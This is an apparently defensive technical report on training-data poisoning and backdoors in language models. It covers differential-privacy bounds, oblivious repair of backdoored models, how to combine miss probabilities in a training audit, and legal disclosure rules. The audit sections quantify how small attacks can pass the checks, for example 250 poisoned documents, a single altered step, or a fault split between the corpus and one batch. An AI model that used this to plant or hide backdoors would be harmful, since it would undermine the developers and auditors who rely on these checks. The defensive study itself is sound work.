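*Differential privacy* limits the influence of individual records within a single model. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a program uses. During training, the program computes the weight change that each record would cause, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

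Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. If S is the set of models with a certain backdoor, the formula limits how much one poisoned record can raise the chance that training produces such a model.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to k records by changing the dataset one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. If the backdoor has probability p₀ with clean data, then with k poisoned records it has probability

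pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, trained entirely with differential privacy at ε = 2.0 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose clean training would produce a certain backdoor with probability one in a million. The table gives the upper limit on the backdoor's probability after poisoning.

| Poisoned records | Factor e^(2k) | Upper limit on the backdoor's probability |
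|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 162,755 | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | None |
| 250 | e^500, or about 10²¹⁷ | None |

With 13 or more records, the second term of the formula alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no protection even against a backdoor that clean training would never produce. Keeping the factor for 250 records below 10 would require an ε of about 0.009, more than 200 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

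The guarantee is weaker still when measured in documents rather than records. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, made by joining short documents and splitting long ones. The training program could also draw the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A poisoned document of 1,000 tokens may be split across two sequences each time, so it could appear in up to 14 records. In the worst case, the formula gives no protection against even one document.

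Even so, an attack with 250 documents might fail. Ma and colleagues attacked simple models trained with differential privacy and did less damage than their formula allows. VaultGemma's developers tested about a million training passages and found none that the model had memorised, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had memorised some. Both results suggest that the noise protects better than the formula guarantees, but neither gives a miss probability for a poisoning attack.

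### How much accuracy the guarantees cost

Levine and Feizi's results for image classifiers show that whether these methods make models too inaccurate to use, a common objection, depends on how much data each part needs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset and attack | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
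|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), any change | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), any change | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, so splitting the data lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into more parts lowers both the accuracy and the certificate, because poorly trained models disagree. The objection is therefore correct for difficult tasks where the attacker can change anything.

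If the attacker can change only the labels, every model can safely learn from all the unlabelled images, and accuracy hardly falls even with 1,000 parts. A language-model developer could similarly pre-train on a trusted corpus and split only the less trusted fine-tuning data. The developer could also use a large ordinary model for most work and the voting models only to confirm risky actions, such as transferring money.

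Differential privacy weakens the whole model. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. The gap was smaller on easy science questions (51.8% against 71.3%) and on a test of social reasoning (46.2% against 49.3%). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a lower average factuality score for VaultGemma's texts about AI, 43.2% against 51.9%. Gemma 3 is a newer generation, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference. VaultGemma's developers say the model performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That loss may be acceptable for protecting privacy, but it is hard to justify for a poisoning guarantee that covers only a handful of records.

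### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Voting and differential privacy have to be part of training. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead describes how to repair a finished model, even if no efficient test can detect its backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80. The correct answers are 17 and 65, which the program adds to get 82. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This answer is almost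 certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs cause errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar repairs work when the correct answers follow certain simple rules:

- **Rules with a few strong patterns.** These include decisions that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no inputs, and shallow decision trees. Any accurate model must contain the strong patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender finds them by querying the model, then builds a new model from them using fresh labelled examples.
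- **Nearly linear rules.** To get a safe answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates. If the model returns 12 at distance 2 and 15 at distance 3, the answer at distance 0 is 6. The defender repeats this on other lines and takes the median.
- **Nearly polynomial rules.** For a polynomial of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on each line.

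The repaired answers are practically the same, or within a small margin, regardless of who trained the original model. The repair can also take much less data than training a new model. Learning a linear rule with n inputs takes on the order of n examples, while the basic linear repair needs no new examples and a number of queries that does not depend on n. However, extrapolation magnifies the model's ordinary errors. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 7 × 10¹¹ for 1,000 inputs and degree 3.

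Two requirements prevent defenders from using these repairs on language models. The defender has to know what kind of rule the correct answers follow, and nobody knows a simple formula that connects the right answer to one prompt with the right answers to other randomly chosen prompts. The proofs also assume a known distribution of inputs, usually a uniform one, but real prompts are far from uniform. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that no repair can work for every source of data.

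They also assume that the attacker controls the model but not the source of the correct answers. A defender who takes fresh examples from the web pages the attacker poisoned could build the backdoor into the repaired model.

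## Stating one overall bound

A verifier who inspects documents and replays training steps gets two miss probabilities, but the publisher who ordered the audit wants one. Combining them takes only a little arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a developer commits to a corpus of a billion documents and to the record of a run with 478,000 steps, the same number as Comma's run. A public random number, announced afterwards, determines which 25 million documents are opened and which 4,780 steps are replayed. The audit passes only if every opened document matches the root, the inspector finds no poison, and every replayed step gives the recorded result.

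| Check | Share checked | Tolerance | Calculation | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection with a sensitivity of 50% | 2.5% of documents | 250 poisoned documents | (1 − 0.5 × 0.025)²⁵⁰ | 4.3% |
| Replay | 1% of steps | 300 altered steps | (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ | 4.9% |

A swapped document has a negligible chance of matching the root, so if either fault is present at or above its tolerance, the audit passes with probability at most 4.9%.

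### Why the larger miss probability counts

The whole audit can pass only if the check that looks for the fault passes, and the other checks can only make a pass less likely:

Pr[all checks pass | fault i] ≤ Pr[check i passes | fault i] ≤ βᵢ

Here βᵢ is the probability that check i misses its fault. A dishonest developer needs only one fault, and the verifier doesn't know which one it faces, so it has to quote the largest βᵢ. Multiplying 4.3% by 4.9% to get 0.2% is valid only if both faults are present and the two checks err independently.

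Statisticians know this rule from quality control. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger showed how a buyer can check a product that must meet several standards. If the buyer tests for each standard separately and accepts the product only if it passes every test, the risk of accepting a bad product stays at the level chosen in advance.

The 4.9% comes from the replay, so inspecting more documents would not lower it. To lower the overall figure to 1%, the verifier would have to inspect 3.7% of the documents and replay 1.5% of the steps.

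Multiplying miss rates is correct when several independent checks look for the same fault. If two independent checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into subgoals and assume that a cheater will attack the one with the lowest chance of detection. For each subgoal, they combine up to six largely independent layers of verification.

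Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations of several subgoals can add up. In the worked audit, an attacker could plant 125 poisoned documents in the corpus and slip another 125 into a single training step. Neither fault reaches its tolerance, and the audit passes about 21% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each subgoal, but halving doesn't help here, because 125 documents fit easily into one batch and there is only one altered step for the replay to detect.

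An honest developer has to pass every check, so the total false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the usual correction, which is to divide the permitted rate by the number of tests. With five checks and a limit of 5%, each check may wrongly reject at most 1% of honest developers.

That standard is hard to meet when a check has thousands of parts. Suppose 0.1% of honest steps failed their replay, which is about the highest rate for whole segments in most of Su and colleagues' tests. At least one of 4,780 steps would then fail in 99% of honest audits. The verifier therefore needs exact replay or a procedure for investigating alarms. However, if investigators wrongly dismiss 10% of true alarms, the replay's miss probability rises from 4.9% to 6.6%.

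### From a pass to a degree of belief

The 4.9% is the chance of a pass if there is a fault. The publisher would rather know the chance of a fault after a pass, which also depends on how likely a fault seemed beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[fault | pass] = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α))

where π is the prior probability of a fault at its tolerance or above, β is the audit's miss probability, and α is its false-alarm rate. If the publisher gives a 10% chance that someone tampered with the run at that level, and there are no false alarms, a pass lowers this to

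0.1 × 0.049 / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

The table shows how this result changes with the prior and with the inspector's sensitivity. In the first three rows, the fault is either 250 poisoned documents or 300 altered steps, and the figures are upper limits.

| Situation | Audit's miss probability | After a pass, prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 50% or more | 4.9% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
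| Sensitivity of 10% | 53% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 35% |
| Sensitivity of 1% | 94% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 48% |
| One altered step | 99% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 49.7% |

The audit barely changes the estimated probability that the data is poisoned if the inspector recognises only 1% of the poison, as the AI judge did with Phantom Transfer. The result in the last row is just as discouraging for a publisher worried about a single poisoned batch.

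A developer who knows the audit's design will also prefer faults it is likely to miss. Suppose the publisher's 10% suspicion is split evenly between widespread tampering and a single altered step. A pass then lowers the total only to 5.5%, nearly all of which is suspicion of the single altered step.

If the prior probability of tampering is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a failed audit raises that probability to about 68%, so nearly a third of the developers who failed would be innocent.

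A publisher and a developer will rarely agree on a prior, so the verifier should report the miss probability and the tolerance and let readers apply their own priors.

### Assumptions without a probability

All these figures hold only if certain assumptions are true, and nobody can justify a probability for several of those assumptions. There is no list of all possible attacks from which to estimate how often an inspector will meet a new kind, and no record of how often auditors take bribes from AI developers.

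| Assumption | How it could fail | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector can recognise the poison | The attacker uses an unknown kind | Name the kinds used to measure sensitivity |
| Nobody colludes | An inspector ignores certain documents on purpose | Have a second team reread some of them |
| The keys are secret | The developer signs false records with a stolen key | Replay steps on independent machines |
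| The hardware works as its maker says | A flaw or a hidden function falsifies results | Repeat the work on another maker's chips |
| Statements of origin are true | A supplier attaches a false licence | Ask a sample of rights holders |

Let q be the chance that one of these assumptions fails in a way that lets a faulty run pass. The miss probability is then q + (1 − q) × 4.9%. If q were 5%, the total would be 9.7%, and extra sampling could not bring it below 5%. The 5% is only an example, and putting it in a report's bound would suggest that someone had measured it.

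Safety engineers often handle this with an *assurance case*, a document that divides one main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists the assumptions behind that evidence. A reader who rejects an assumption can see which smaller claims depend on it. If the inspector took a bribe, for example, the claim about poisoned documents is no longer supported, but the one about altered steps still is. The framework of Baker and colleagues is similar in that compliance follows if all its subclaims are true, but they note that the verifier will never be completely certain of each and may have to settle for, say, 90% confidence.

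Election officials have more practice with this problem. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. *Auditing Hamiltonian Elections* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2021) breaks the result into assertions, such as that one candidate got more votes than another. Officials enlarge the sample until it confirms every assertion or they have counted all the ballots by hand. With a risk limit of 1%, a wrong result has at most a 1% chance of going uncorrected. According to *Doing More With Less* (2025), about fifteen US states require or authorise such audits.

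The risk limit assumes the paper ballots are accurate. A separate *compliance audit* therefore first checks whether anyone could have lost, added, altered or swapped ballots. *SOBA* (2011) recommends declaring no outcome if the election fails this audit. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate. Even an intact paper trail can be wrong. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) cites research in which only 7% of voters would notice that a machine had printed a different vote from the one they chose.

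A training-data audit could likewise begin by establishing when the developer published the root, who held the keys and who drew the random numbers. It could also copy the rule for missing ballots. As *MERGE* (2024) explains, auditors treat a missing ballot as whatever ballot would most increase the risk. A verifier should count a document that the developer can't produce as poisoned, and a step with a missing record as altered.

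Blom and colleagues point out that Virginia audited its elections only after certifying them, so the audits could not stop a wrong result from becoming final. A training-data audit that ends after the model's release is likewise too late to prevent that release.

When an election audit finds a problem, officials can fall back on a full hand count, which settles the result if the paper trail is sound. A verifier can likewise fall back on a full replay to check the use claim. Harmlessness has no equivalent check, because even reading every document may miss poisoned data.

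### What current rules let an outsider check

Legal disclosure duties require far less than such an audit. In the EU's public summary, developers must list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, while smaller companies may list fewer. They must also name their crawlers and the large public datasets they used. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they give the amount of data only in very broad ranges. The owner of an unlisted website can ask whether a developer used its content, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

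EU regulators have stronger powers than the public. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An evaluation could include statistical tests for a particular collection, but the summary contains no hash or training record for regulators to check.

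California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose, among other things, whether their training data include copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed the data. Popular AI notes that the law sets no penalties of its own and that OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners. The disclosure requirement was still in force at the end of November 2026 despite xAI's challenge.

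Baker and colleagues propose a much broader system, in which developers would declare their models, data and code through technology that keeps them confidential, and a government body or third party would check that training happened as declared and that the data have the required properties. The system's layers are security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three could expose collusion or a stolen key, which no sampling formula covers, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Developers will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research advances substantially.

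| Rule or proposal | Bytes | Origin | Use | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | No | Leads to follow up, but no proof | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Leads to follow up, but no proof | No | No |
| Layered verification (Baker and colleagues) | Yes, for declared data | Only through staff or intelligence | Yes, for large violations | Only properties with a reliable test |
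| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, for large violations | Only what a chosen classifier can flag |

The two proposals describe what a verifier could check once someone had built the systems. Even then, an attack as small as 250 documents could go undetected. Baker and colleagues say their approach could verify a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers 100%, because breaking a 100% rule may take very little computation.

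### How to report the result

*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) has a good model for an honest conclusion. After a risk-limiting audit, either the reported winners match what a perfect count of the paper trail would show, or an event has occurred whose probability is no larger than the risk limit. For the worked audit, a similar statement would be:

*If the corpus under the published root contained at least 250 poisoned documents of the kinds tested, or the run contained at least 300 altered steps, this audit would have passed with probability at most 4.9%, assuming that the inspector recognises such documents at least half the time, with independent errors, that replay exposes every altered step, that the draws were random, that nobody colluded, and that the keys and hardware were sound; the audit did not check where the documents came from.*

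The sentence is long, but shorter versions tend to be wrong:

- "The data are 95% certain to be clean." This confuses the miss probability with the probability of a fault after a pass, and ignores the prior.
- "The two checks together miss only 0.2% of faults." This multiplies miss probabilities that belong to different faults.
- "The auditor verified 2.5% of the documents and 1% of the training." Without a tolerance and a sensitivity, these percentages say nothing about the chance of missing an attack.
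- "At least 99.9999% of the documents are clean." Even if true, this allows 1,000 poisoned documents in a billion, four times the audit's tolerance.
- "The training data are verified." A reader could take this to cover all four claims, including origin, which the audit never examined.
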